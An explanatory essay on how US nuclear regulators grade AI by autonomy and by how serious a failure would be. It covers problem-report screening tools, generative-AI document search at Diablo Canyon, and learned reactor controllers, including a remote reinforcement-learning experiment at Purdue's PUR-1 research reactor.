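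The grid below sorts hypothetical systems at two of the NRC's autonomy levels into the four regions. Their placement is an interpretation, but the requirements for each owner come from the paper.

| | Failure has minimal or no impact | Failure could significantly affect safety or security |
|---|---|---|
| NRC Level 2: a human vets the advice and acts | **Region one.** A model recommends when to change an air filter. The owner may have more flexibility in deploying it. | **Region three.** A model predicts when a reactor vessel will become brittle. The owner needs a robust process for verifying its output. |
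| NRC Level 3: an algorithm acts and a human supervises | **Region two.** A trained controller adjusts the flow in a minor cooling system. The owner has to maintain the model and follow a preset process for changing it. | **Region four.** A trained controller raises and lowers reactor power. It has to work properly, or sturdier equipment has to limit the harm when it fails. |

Under Table 1 alone, the two models in the top row are at the same level, below the cooling controller. When consequence is also considered, the vessel model needs much more evidence than the air-filter model, and arguably more than the cooling controller. The invoice-paying software also falls clearly in region two of the scheme.

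In the 2023 plan, the staff wrote that higher autonomy may require greater regulatory scrutiny, but in the 2024 paper, the potential for greater scrutiny rises with the significance of a failure. Autonomy matters mainly because people have less time to respond to a fault when the AI acts on its own.

### Whether anyone has time to check

The regulators distinguish the vessel model from the power controller by whether a human can verify the output before it takes effect. A person may in principle be able to check each of a controller's decisions, but not "within a reasonable time limit". This is a better test than asking who makes the decision, and it can give a different result.

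The regulators named the halves of their autonomy scale after the NRC's levels but described them in terms of time, and they don't discuss what to do when a system fits one half by level and the other by time. Suppose software recommends closing a valve during a fault and gives the operator ten seconds to press "approve". The system looks like NRC Level 2 because a human formally makes the decision. But if checking the recommendation takes five minutes, the operator can't do it, and the plant needs the protections that the regulators want for a system that acts alone. Conversely, a trained controller at NRC Level 3 might make one small adjustment a day, which an engineer has hours to examine and reverse.

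Having enough time doesn't guarantee a proper check either. The regulators warn that people may come to assume the machine is always right and effectively skip the verification. An engineer who has accepted 500 correct predictions in a row might spend very little time on the next one. The vessel model would then have no working check, even though neither the software nor the written procedure had changed. The regulators therefore want attention to complacency throughout a system's life, and suggest alarms for questionable performance and displays of the AI's uncertainty.

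Joining NRC Levels 3 and 4 is reasonable for a fast controller, because a supervisor may make little difference. With a slow controller, however, a supervisor can prevent most of the harm. The combined level doesn't account for this, so an owner who keeps a competent person watching gets no credit for it in the choice of region.

### Deciding how serious a failure would be

The consequence scale also has a gap, because a failure's impact can be more than minimal but less than significant. An example might be a model that sometimes recommends testing a backup pump a month late. The regulators describe their chart as only one way to think about the matter and don't claim that it quantifies risk. That is fine for a discussion paper, but a company deciding whether it needs the NRC's approval would need a clearer boundary. It would probably have to go back to 10 CFR 50.59 and its test for a "more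 than minimal" increase.

Consequences can also be hard to estimate when the AI seems to have little to do with safety. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyzes maintenance data for a plant's turbine and finds work that the owner can cut. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can trip the reactor, and each reactor trip puts a demand on the safety systems.

As a hypothetical example, if the reactor trips twice a year for this reason, and the safety systems fail to cope with one trip in 100,000, this chain of events damages the core about twice in 100,000 years. If the maintenance cuts double the number of trips, they also double the expected frequency of damage, even though the AI never touched a safety system and a person may have approved every cut.

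So separating consequence from autonomy doesn't remove the old dispute over the word "could". Someone still has to decide which chains of events are realistic enough to count. The regulators do offer three practical questions about an AI tool:

- Can it introduce a fault?
- Can it miss a fault that already exists?
- Can people verify its output by other means?

The answers would affect the tool's place in a plant's safety classification. They also partly answer Westinghouse's question about AI used only for design. A design tool can introduce a fault, but it needs less attention if tests of the finished product can reliably find that fault. The regulators place AI that helps to design safety systems in region three, along with the vessel model.

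In some cases the regulators expect owners to have trouble justifying any use of AI, because a failure would be so serious and no conventional system could take over. They are less concerned where AI reduces an existing danger. For example, a machine might take over work in a glove box, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material, and spare the operators a radiation dose. The risk of the machine damaging the enclosure may be negligible by comparison.

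They generally advise using the simplest technology that will do the job and putting conventional equipment around the AI to limit what it can do. For example, a simple device might stop a trained controller from moving reactor power by more than one percent an hour. The controller's level of autonomy would stay the same, but its worst possible failure would be much less serious. A developer gets no credit for this under Table 1, but would under a scheme that includes consequence.

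According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance from any of the three agencies. If one of them accepts an AI system, the others may still do their own assessment. The paper also repeats Dennis's newer definition of autonomy and allows that a system might be autonomous without AI, a possibility the 2023 plan's footnote rules out.

### Is review before use worth the cost?

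The nuclear industry worries that the NRC will review too much. In *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, Slider and Voelsing (2025) reported for NEI that there were "hundreds of use cases" across every department of a plant, many of which just help staff find the right information. If even a tenth of these needed license amendments, owners and reviewers would spend a lot of time on software that has little effect on safety. Some owners would give up before applying, as NEI warned in 2022.

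Delay can also make a plant less safe. A model that detects failing pumps doesn't detect any while its owner waits for approval.

According to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop*, NEI asked for a flexible regulatory framework at the NRC meeting, which had about 430 participants. Industry participants also asked the NRC to consider "sandboxes" in which companies and the agency could work together on AI for safety-related uses.

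The main reason to review some systems before anyone uses them is that people would otherwise find errors too late. According to the three regulators, no method exists for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. Testing becomes harder as a system gets more complex, because the number of internal states grows quickly. If a system keeps adapting, earlier evidence that it works can soon be out of date. And if several reactors use the same model, they may all share its flaw. Inspectors can deal with obviously bad advice about air filters after a model is in use, but a subtle error in a model of vessel embrittlement could go unnoticed through years of inspections.

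A rough calculation shows how the decision to review a system before use depends on both autonomy and consequence. Let *f* be the chance that the system has a serious flaw, *v* the chance that nobody stops the flaw before it does harm, *r* the chance that a review would find the flaw, *H* the cost of the harm, and *C* the cost of the review, including delay. Review before use is worthwhile if *f* × *v* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*.

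Suppose that *f* is 5 percent, *r* is 50 percent and the review costs $500,000. If people vetting the system's advice would stop four out of five flaws, *v* is 20 percent, and the review is worthwhile only when the possible harm exceeds $100 million. If nobody supervises the system and *v* is 100 percent, the threshold falls to $20 million. So removing the human strengthens the case for review, as the staff assumed in the 2023 plan. But the possible harm from an air-filter model is far below both thresholds, and the harm from a vessel model might well exceed both, since a bad prediction could end a plant's life early or hide a real danger.

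Nobody should set policy with these numbers, because the NRC and the industry don't know *f* or *r* for AI, and *v* is hard to estimate when an error isn't apparent. Still, judging from the calculation, the two sides seem to disagree less about principle than about who should bear the uncertainty. NEI's members fear paying for reviews that find nothing, while the regulators are reluctant to assume that a system is harmless before they have evidence. Sandboxes could help by producing some of the missing evidence while the stakes are low, though they wouldn't produce much about rare accidents.

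Deciding whether a system needs an NRC review already requires judging how serious its failure could be. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner usually makes that judgment, and inspectors can look at it later. This keeps harmless tools out of the NRC's queue, but it relies on the owner noticing problems like the extra turbine trips.

### Guidance by topic instead of by level

While the three regulators were grading AI by autonomy and consequence, the NRC also hired the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) to check whether the agency's existing rules could handle AI. SwRI examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, in which the NRC describes acceptable ways to meet those regulations. The final report came out in October 2024. According to the NRC's web page on preparing for AI in the industry, SwRI concluded overall that the framework is "generally sufficient".

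Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, published a detailed account of the findings. SwRI asked whether people could use AI within each guide's scope, and whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that use and adequate for evaluating it. It found potential gaps in 71 guides, fewer than one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories by subject, not by autonomy level.

Levels of autonomy do come up in one category, control room habitability. Some guides explain how to give operators clean air and protect them from radiation during an accident. SwRI thought this guidance could focus on protecting equipment rather than operators if AI allowed different levels of autonomous operation, up to full autonomy. More autonomy would then remove a reason for a requirement, the opposite of what one might expect from the 2023 plan.

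Several other categories concern work that the guides assume a human will do. The largest covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where a guide might assume that a technician takes the readings. A model that reminds the technician to take them does not conflict with the guide's wording, but a system that takes the readings and acts on them might. The difference between the two is roughly the step from NRC Level 2 to NRC Level 3. The regulations pose fewer problems because most of them require an action without specifying that a human must do it.

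Some of the clearest conflicts between AI and the regulations involve models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (how well steel resists cracking), for which the regulations call for physics-based methods with particular attributes. The regulations could therefore be an obstacle to using a purely learned model of the reactor vessel's steel, even if an engineer checked every prediction.

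In February 2025 Dennis called the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). He thought it would be harder to show that a particular AI system was explainable enough to meet them. The agency was still deciding whether it needed one central guide for everyone from license applicants to its own reviewers.

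By September an NRC working group had considered nine options. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists five preferred ones, ranging from an informal desk guide for staff to a universal regulatory guide on AI. The four less desirable options were to revise the existing guides one by one, rely on outside standards, change nothing, or write new rules.

The group recommended that each subject area choose the kind of document that suited it, starting with topics where AI would soon affect regulated work, such as online equipment monitoring. A desk guide might suit inspectors but wouldn't help anyone develop a cybersecurity plan. SwRI had leaned more toward general guides on issues common to many uses, including data quality, tests for rare events and fail-safe design. The slides don't mention autonomy levels, whereas European aviation regulators have attached requirements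 to theirs.

Working by topic lets specialists write useful guidance without first settling what "human oversight" means for every system in a plant. Specialists in monitoring, for example, know which errors matter in a pump or a valve. The main risk is that the guides will be inconsistent. The monitoring guide might treat a daily check by an engineer as adequate supervision, while the cybersecurity guide might require someone to watch continuously. A system that falls under both would then have two standards for the same human role. A common scale could prevent this if its terms were clear enough.

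Dennis noted that the lack of guidance makes it hard for both applicants and reviewers to judge whether a submission is complete. Early meetings and shared drafts had helped. He also asked the industry whether it would prefer NRC guidance or an approach that companies developed themselves.

Later work has followed these topics. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* gives the agenda for a March 2026 symposium, which includes a review of a draft report on a "tabletop" research project with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories. An earlier session on the project covered the safety analysis of machine learning used to monitor the condition of equipment. Dennis expected the resulting report to give options for evaluating various uses.

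In May 2026 the NRC sought a contractor to study the cybersecurity of AI at reactors, for up to $250,000, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026). The contractor would draft a framework for assessing AI and compare AI's particular risks with the agency's cybersecurity guide to find gaps. Another main task was to inventory how plants use AI or plan to, so the agency was still gathering basic facts about what it might have to review.

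### Two strategic plans and no binding levels

The 2025 plan, *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by Scott Flanders, then the NRC's chief AI officer, set goals for making staff more productive, training them to use AI and building the systems they need. It did not address how to match review effort to autonomy. Its five-stage scale measures how mature the NRC's own use of AI is, though readers could mistake it for a successor to Table 1. Flanders didn't mention the 2023 plan or its autonomy levels, or say that he was replacing anything.

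The 2023 plan probably still stands, because it runs until September 2027 and in November 2026 the NRC still cited the project plan that implements it. But the agency gives it little prominence. That month, the NRC's main AI page listed only the 2025 document among the agency's accomplishments, under the name "the NRC's AI Strategic Plan".

Probably no binding rule or regulatory guide uses the five levels either. The staff have concluded that the existing framework mostly works for AI, and the working group put new rulemaking among its less desirable options. A narrower rule could still use the levels, but the NRC's pages about its AI work don't mention one. For now, a plant owner who wants to know how much review a system needs has to start with the existing rules, whatever the system's NRC level.

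In November 2025, the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page listed further development of the regulatory framework for AI among the agency's plans for the next twelve months. The agency held its seventh AI workshop on September 15, 2026. The meeting notice (NRC, 2026) listed updates on "regulatory readiness plans" and on considerations for AI in the industry, and demonstrations of the agency's own tools, but did not mention autonomy levels.

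The contractor's final report on regulatory rigor at different levels of autonomous operation is due by the end of December 2026 under the original schedule. The NRC's AI pages from November don't mention the report or a draft.

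## AI that sorts problem reports and searches plant documents

Owners of US nuclear plants already use AI to sort staff reports of problems and to find documents. A mistake in either job could affect the reactor if people act on it, because plants rely on problem reports to learn what needs fixing and technicians work from the documents. Both jobs look like the harmless office work at NRC Level 1 because neither involves operating equipment.

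### How plants handle problem reports

US plants have to find and correct "conditions adverse to quality" promptly. Each plant does this through a corrective action program, in which staff report anything they find wrong. The problems reported range from a cracked sidewalk to a condition that could make the plant unsafe, according to NEI's *CAP Intelligent Advisor*.

People then screen the reports, deciding whether each problem is a condition adverse to quality, how serious it is, which department should handle it and what work to order. In *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, described one plant with about 9,000 reports a year. A committee of five or six people met four times a week to screen them, with input from 20 to 30 others, and managers met three times a week to review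 the results. Screening cost about $1 million a year, or $112 per report.

Most reports describe minor problems, and the hard part is spotting the few that don't. For example, a technician might write that a valve "took a couple of tries to close", which matters a lot if the valve has to stop a leak during an accident.

### What a screening tool produces

Developers train a screening model on a plant's old reports and the decisions people made about them. For each new report, the model predicts the decision and gives a confidence score. Idaho National Laboratory offers one such tool for license, MIRACLE, which scores whether a report describes a condition adverse to quality. Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues report in *MIRACLE* that it performs 5 percent better than other products, but they don't say what they measured. In slides presented at an NRC workshop in November 2021, the utility Exelon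 described software that also attaches a written reason to each decision.

Much of the public detail about these tools comes from NuclearN, a company that sells one. NuclearN wrote the EPRI report, and one of the report's two investigators, Bradley Fox, told the NRC in 2022 that the company had a product running at NRC Level 1. The report covers several utilities without naming them.

"Utility G" built its own system. From fall 2019 to summer 2021, the software only suggested answers, and a committee still reviewed the reports. The utility then let about a tenth of its roughly 20,000 reports a year skip the committee, and later a fifth. EPRI says the severity ratings on these reports were 100 percent accurate, but that figure wouldn't reflect errors nobody has noticed.

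"Utility D" used IBM's Watson. After extra training, the system was 96.9 percent accurate on a report's priority and 83.1 percent accurate on its severity. These figures are hard to interpret because EPRI says only about 2 percent of reports may fall into the serious class, depending on the plant. At such a plant, software that marked every report as minor would be about 98 percent accurate but would miss every serious problem. EPRI warns against relying on raw accuracy. The share of important reports that the tool identifies would be a more useful figure.

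### Two missed reports a year

The numbers in this example are invented. A plant gets 10,000 reports a year, and 2 percent of them, or 200, are important to safety. Its screening tool catches 99 percent of these and marks the other two as minor. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,800 minor reports as important. This leaves 8,822 reports marked minor, including the two important ones.

Suppose staff working without the tool would recognize 97 percent of important reports. (EPRI anecdotally estimates that people get most screening decisions right 95 to 99 percent of the time.) Suppose also that staff never dismiss an important report the tool has flagged, and that the tool and the staff make mistakes independently.

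| Way of working | Important reports missed per year | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read every report, without AI | 6 | NRC Level 0 |
| Staff read every report and see the tool's rating | 0.06, or one in about 17 years | NRC Level 2 |
| Staff read only the 1,178 reports the tool flags | 2 | NRC Level 3 |

The tool in the middle row fits NRC Level 2 better than Level 1, because a person vets a recommendation that could affect safety. One could argue for Level 1 because the tool sorts paperwork, a person reads every report, and a later test or inspection might reveal a fault that both the tool and the reader missed. But Level 1 is for AI that "would not affect" safety, and part of this tool's purpose is to pick out safety problems, so it would affect safety if it led people to overlook a broken pump.

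The figure of 0.06 is optimistic, though. Both the tool and the reader might misclassify a vaguely worded report. Staff may also grow complacent and skim reports the tool marks as minor, as experiments on people supervising automation suggest. If staff overlooked half of the tool's misses, the plant would miss one important report a year.

When staff stop reading the reports that the tool marks as minor, nobody vets those decisions, and the tool no longer fits the description of NRC Level 2. It is closest to NRC Level 3 if someone supervises it, for example by checking a sample. If nobody supervises it, it fits the heading of NRC Level 4, although "operation" and "control" don't describe filing a report well.

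Under these assumptions, the plant misses two important reports, down from six without AI. But that is about 33 times as many as it would miss if staff used the tool and kept reading everything. An owner who makes this change gives up about a third of the safety benefit to save reading time.

### Deciding which reports can skip the committee

An owner who wants to automate some of the screening has to decide how high the model's confidence must be before a report skips the committee. EPRI calculates the break-even confidence by dividing the cost of a wrong decision by the sum of that cost and the value of a right decision. If a right decision saves $100 and a wrong one costs $2,400, the model's confidence should be at least 96 percent.

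That calculation works for mistakes like sending a report to the wrong department. But if the mistake hides a fault that later costs $1 million, the break-even point is 99.99 percent. Confidence scores probably aren't accurate enough for a threshold that high, since EPRI warns that they are "almost always miscalibrated" in real use. EPRI recommends starting with very high thresholds and lowering them slowly. Owners can also add rules that send reports on certain subjects to people regardless of the score.

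EPRI also recommends taking a random sample of the reports that would have skipped the committee and having people screen them without knowing which ones they are. In the invented plant, a 5 percent sample would cover about 441 reports a year and have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of the two important reports the tool missed. If the tool deteriorated and caught only 90 percent of important reports, it would miss 20 a year, and the chance of sampling at least one would rise to 64 percent. Sampling is therefore a decent way to notice that a tool has become much worse, but a poor way to catch the individual reports it missed.

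The sample also gives developers fresh decisions by people for retraining the model. Developers shouldn't retrain a model on its own past decisions, because this can make it more confident in its mistakes. Decisions by people become scarcer as the plant automates more.

### One tool at more than one level

Utility G's system was at two levels on the same day. When it suggested answers to the committee, it was at NRC Level 2. When it screened a report that skipped the committee, it was closer to NRC Level 3. The utility had to change its database workflow to let reports skip the committee, but it didn't need a different model. (Those reports still went on to a management review, so the utility had removed one human check, not all of them.)

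By mid-2019, the utility had also fully automated its trend codes, which are labels that help staff look for patterns across many reports. A wrong label usually does little harm, so NRC Level 1 seems right for this work even if nobody checks the labels. The same report could get a trend code at NRC Level 1 and a severity rating at NRC Level 2 or 3.

Staff habits alone can also change a tool's level. In the invented plant, the written procedure might require staff to read every report. After a quiet year, they might start approving the minor ones in batches without opening them. The tool would then be making the decisions on those reports, even though the screen would look the same and the records would still show a human approving each decision.

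Something like this may have happened at Utility D, where the tool officially gave recommendations. In August 2020 the utility's committee began to "grade by exception", which presumably meant concentrating on ratings that looked wrong, and the plant used the tool to eliminate the committee's meeting. How much vetting remained depends on how many reports people still opened. To find that out, a regulator would need the plant's procedure and some evidence that staff follow it, not just a description of the software.

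### Document search at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant. In November 2024 it announced that it would install Neutron Enterprise, a search tool from the startup Atomic Canyon. *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (World Nuclear News, 2024) described the installation as reportedly the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant.

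PG&E introduced the tool in stages. Early users could search only public regulatory documents, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). The next stage was to search and summarize the plant's own instructions and reports. Staff began using the tool regularly in August 2025, a PG&E representative said in KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026).

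The tool finds and briefly summarizes documents, and the worker who asked is supposed to check the result. PG&E's Maureen Zawalick called it a "copilot" but not a "decision-maker". The companies don't appear to have published how often its searches miss a document or its summaries are wrong.

Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told The Markup that the searches aren't risky, because a worker who can't find something can go back to the old way of looking. That fallback helps when a search obviously fails, but not when the results look complete and leave out the latest version of a procedure, because the worker has no reason to keep looking. A wrong summary doesn't change the document, but that only protects a worker who opens it.

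For example, a technician might ask how tightly to fasten the bolts on a pump, and the tool might summarize an outdated procedure. If the technician uses the tool only to find procedures, then checks and follows the current one, that use fits NRC Level 1. If the technician instead takes the number from the summary, the same tool has made a recommendation that could affect safety. That goes beyond Level 1 but doesn't quite meet the description of NRC Level 2, because nobody vetted the recommendation.

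The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed group that advises on the plant, learned of the deal from the news. It made two fact-finding visits and had no safety concerns. In February 2026 its consultant Richard McWhorter still saw no significant concerns, KCBX reported, but he recommended frequent reviews because the technology could affect safe operation. He wasn't applying the NRC's levels, but his advice shows why "could" is an awkward boundary, since a tool can be harmless in its current use and still be worth watching. Executives at the plant and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually have a more direct role in plant operations.

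### Who reviews these tools

The NRC seems to have left both kinds of tool largely to plant owners. EPRI said the first screening tools, from 2017 to 2019, received "minimal regulatory scrutiny", and it expected the agency to concentrate on AI that directly affects the plant. Lauderdale said his company briefs the NRC voluntarily but has no official relationship with it. Because neither kind of tool alters plant equipment, an owner can probably install one under 10 CFR 50.59 without a license amendment.

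Inspectors look at the corrective action program itself. The procedure in NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2024) includes trend reviews twice a year, follow-up of four to eight selected issues a year, and a team inspection every two years. Inspectors could find a badly screened report this way, whether a person or a model had screened it. But with thousands of reports a year, they can follow up only a few in depth and may overlook a report marked minor.

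AI could also affect what inspectors see. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes using it to analyze plant data and show that a plant's reporting and screening meet the inspection requirements. If the same model sorted the reports and prepared this evidence, it could mark a serious report as minor and then leave it out of the evidence. An inspector would need to sample the original reports to find it.

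The NRC is working on a more detailed way to grade scrutiny for a different use, equipment monitoring. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) lists four factors: the component's importance to risk, what the monitoring does, what a failure would mean and how mature the technology is. These factors would be hard to apply to a screening tool because it handles reports about everything from sidewalks to reactor vessels. The NRC would have to grade the tool by its worst possible mistake or grade different types of report separately.

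### Why owners start with paperwork

Plants already have tens of thousands of old reports, each with the decision people made, so developers don't have to collect new training data. The model can take minutes to process a report without delaying anyone. Before relying on it, an owner can run it beside the committee for a year and count how often their decisions differ, which is much harder to do with a controller that moves equipment.

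Using AI to search documents is also easy to justify. Zawalick estimated that Diablo Canyon's staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures.

Savings only partly explain the order in which owners adopt AI. In a separate analysis of work management, the process that turns problems into maintenance jobs, Idaho National Laboratory (2024) estimated that AI could save $0.88 million a year per reactor in screening and $7.72 million in planning. If savings were all that mattered, owners would start with planning. Screening probably also appeals to them because the tools are easy to check and have a good chance of avoiding an NRC review.

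Companies have since applied AI to other paperwork. The agendas of the NRC's AI meetings include a document search bot at the reactor developer TerraPower in March 2025 and AI-assisted engineering at the plant owner Constellation in March 2026. But the consultancy ScottMadden finds that only a smaller group of tools has moved beyond general office use and pilots into everyday plant work. NuclearN is more optimistic about screening, and its *Backlogs are risk* advertises time savings based on the assumption that software screens about half of a plant's reports, well above the fifth screened by software at Utility G.

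At an NRC workshop in September 2025, Fox spoke about using AI for 10 CFR 50.59 documents, in which an owner works out whether a change needs the agency's approval. A tool that drafts these documents doesn't control plant equipment, and an engineer may check every page. It is still at NRC Level 2 because, if it overlooks one of the criteria and the engineer doesn't notice, the owner could make a change that the NRC should have reviewed first.

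## Reactors designed to run without operators at the controls

Several companies want to build reactors small enough to move in a few shipping containers, and some hope to run them without a crew in a control room. These microreactors would produce anything from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, according to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), and could supply remote communities, military bases or disaster relief. A reactor with nobody at the controls can be at NRC Level 0, and the first ones may well be, even though microreactors seem like the obvious candidates for Levels 3 and 4.

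Staffing costs are a strong reason to run a reactor without an operating crew. Under 10 CFR 50.54(m), a plant with one operating power reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other operators on site on every shift. One senior operator has to be in the control room, and another licensed person has to be at the controls. Filling four posts around the clock takes about 17 people, before allowing for leave and training. If each costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure) and the plant runs 90 percent of the time, the crew costs about 43 cents per megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt plant and about $86 at a 5-megawatt plant.

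### What would turn the drums

Most operating reactors adjust their power with control rods. Some microreactor designs, including ones from Westinghouse and HolosGen, use control drums in regular operation. A control drum is a cylinder with neutron-absorbing boron carbide along one side. Turning that side toward the core removes neutrons and lowers the power, and turning it away raises it (Michigan Engineering, *reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control*, 2025).

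The motor that turns the drum can take its instructions from a person, a fixed program or a trained model. A common fixed program is the PID controller (for "proportional, integral, derivative"). If *e* is the gap between the target power and the measured power, the controller turns the drum at a rate of

*K*₁*e* + *K*₂∫*e* d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*.

The first term responds to the present gap, the second to gaps that have built up over time, and the third to how quickly the gap is changing. Engineers choose the three constants before the reactor starts.

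A learned controller replaces this formula with a model trained by reinforcement learning. The model tries many drum movements, gets a score for how closely the power followed its target, and is adjusted to score better. The Michigan researchers did this on a simulated reactor. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a learned drum controller with a PID controller, also in simulation. Majdi Radaideh, the Michigan study's senior author, thinks learned controllers are better suited to real-time control than model predictive control, another conventional method, which has to solve an optimization problem repeatedly while the reactor runs.

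It isn't clear that any commercial microreactor developer plans to use a learned controller. Oklo's 2022 comment to the NRC was about automation without AI, though it didn't describe how Oklo's own reactor would work. Even outside the nuclear industry, PID and model predictive control still dominate in practice. The first commercial microreactors will probably use fixed rules to move their control drums or rods, because engineers and reviewers already know how to analyze such rules. If so, a reactor advertised as autonomous would be at NRC Level 0, unless it used AI for something else.

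The 2023 plan's footnote also doesn't clearly cover models trained in simulators. It defines an autonomous system by training on "data collected about the system", but a simulator generates its own data. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, note that real-time data from operating reactors are often unavailable, so most academic projects of this kind use synthetic or simulated data. Read literally, the footnote might exclude the main way of training a reactor controller. The staff surely didn't intend that, but they would need to reword the footnote before anyone relied on it.

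### One power reduction under three controllers

In this invented example, a 5-megawatt reactor supplies a small town. At 10 p.m. the town's grid signals lower demand for electricity, and the reactor has to reduce its power from 100 percent to 60 percent over 40 minutes. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, then builds up in the fuel for several hours. The controller has to turn the drums slowly outward to hold the power at 60 percent, then inward again as the xenon decays.

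Suppose first that a PID controller adjusts the control drums with nobody watching. If the power is two percentage points above its target, the controller turns the drums inward at a rate that an engineer could have calculated in advance. A separate rule stops the drums and then shuts down the reactor if two power sensors disagree. The reactor supplies the town with electricity without any human action, but it is at NRC Level 0 because the controller doesn't use AI.

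Now suppose a trained model turns the drums while an operator watches from a control station 300 miles away. This is NRC Level 3. During the night, one of the model's sensors begins to read low, so the model turns the drums too far outward. Separate sensors set off an alarm at 65 percent power, and an automatic protection system shuts down the reactor at 110 percent. If the power rises by two points a minute, the operator has 22.5 minutes between the alarm and the shutdown, which is probably enough time to find the fault and take over. If it rises by two points a second, the operator has 22.5 seconds. (These times ignore the reactor's own tendency to resist a rise in power.)

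The override also depends on equipment and practice. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute's study of NRC guidance left open whether AI systems should have switches for handing control to an operator. A remote operator also needs a working connection, and the plant needs a fallback if that connection fails, such as a simple fixed rule that shuts down the reactor after a minute without contact. An operator who hasn't moved the drums manually in three years may not do it well when needed.

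In the third case, the same trained model runs with nobody watching, which is NRC Level 4. The protection system still follows fixed rules and shuts down the reactor at 110 percent. A fast fault ends much as it did with an operator, but a slow one leaves the town without electricity after a shutdown that an operator might have prevented. An operator would matter far more if the protection system also failed.

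| | Fixed rules, nobody watching | Trained model, operator can override | Trained model, nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the drum movements | A formula and constants that engineers chose | Training | Training |
| What can stop a mistake | Automatic protection | The operator or automatic protection | Automatic protection |
| Level | NRC Level 0 | NRC Level 3 | NRC Level 4 |

The first and third reactors have the same protection and the same number of people watching, yet they are at opposite ends of the scale. A decent argument for this difference is that an engineer can work out how a formula will respond to any input, while a trained model may respond strangely to situations unlike those in its training. The Southwest Research Institute wanted designs to detect such inputs and stop errors from spreading.

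The difference may be smaller than the scale implies, though. Fixed programs also contain mistakes, and programmers can fail to foresee a situation. A trained drum controller might have only a few inputs, such as the power, the target, the temperature and the drum's position. With 100 possible values for each of these four, there are 100 million combinations, and a computer could check the controller's response to all of them fairly quickly. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way. Even for the drum controller, checking each response wouldn't show that the controller is safe, because a long series of individually reasonable movements can make the power swing up and down.

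### A learned controller on a real reactor

In July 2026 a reinforcement learning model adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes the experiment, which the laboratory ran with Purdue and the University of Illinois.

PUR-1 suits this work because it was the first US reactor licensed to operate with fully digital instruments and controls. Purdue's engineers have built a "digital twin" of it, a set of models that runs in step with the reactor and can send instructions back to it. But many nuclear facilities let data flow only outward, to protect against cyberattacks. Among other design requirements, Theos and colleagues say such a twin must forecast far enough ahead for someone to evaluate a recommendation before acting on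 it.

The experiment linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud system in Virginia. The researchers first used what they called a digital control loop to adjust the power automatically from Idaho. They then added the reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the physics inside the reactor. The system calculated movements for one auxiliary control rod and sent them to PUR-1. It smoothed out small fluctuations in power without anyone at the reactor moving a rod by hand.

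The task was modest. The model made fine adjustments with an auxiliary rod, and the announcement doesn't mention it starting up the reactor, making a large power change or handling a fault. The announcement also gives no figures for how steady the power was, how long the model was in control, or how its performance compared with the simpler loop's. The reactor's own safety controls could overrule the system throughout. They "always have the final say in this experiment," said Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's scientific computing and AI division.

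The two stages are a good test of Table 1, although the table covers commercial activities and PUR-1 is a research reactor. If the first loop followed fixed rules, as its name suggests, it was at NRC Level 0. Adding the trained model, with researchers supervising, moved the system to NRC Level 3. The reactor and its safety controls were the same in both stages, so the worst possible outcome probably changed very little, but adding the model did change how easily the researchers could predict the rod's next movement.

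A commercial developer would need other kinds of evidence. Holding a small reactor steady for an afternoon doesn't show that a model can manage xenon overnight, or that it will still work when the fuel is five years old. In a paper published the month after the announcement, Theos and colleagues still list autonomous control among the uses that their digital twin lays the groundwork for evaluating.

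### How many people the rules require

The ordinary rules wouldn't allow any of the three controllers in the example at a US power reactor. Two have no licensed operator, and the third's operator is 300 miles from the controls. The grid's signal is also a problem, because NRC staff say the existing section 50.54 doesn't permit "load following", in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. A developer could ask for exemptions, but would have to do so for each plant.

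Newer rules are more flexible. The NRC issued Part 53 in March and described it as the first new framework for licensing reactors in decades (NRC, 2026). The rule took effect on April 29. According to the American Nuclear Society, it supports smaller operating crews and "generally licensed reactor operators," among other things. A general license covers a class of people, so these operators don't apply to the NRC individually.

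In May the NRC proposed a further set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. An executive order set a deadline of November 23, 2026, for the final version. Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under that order.

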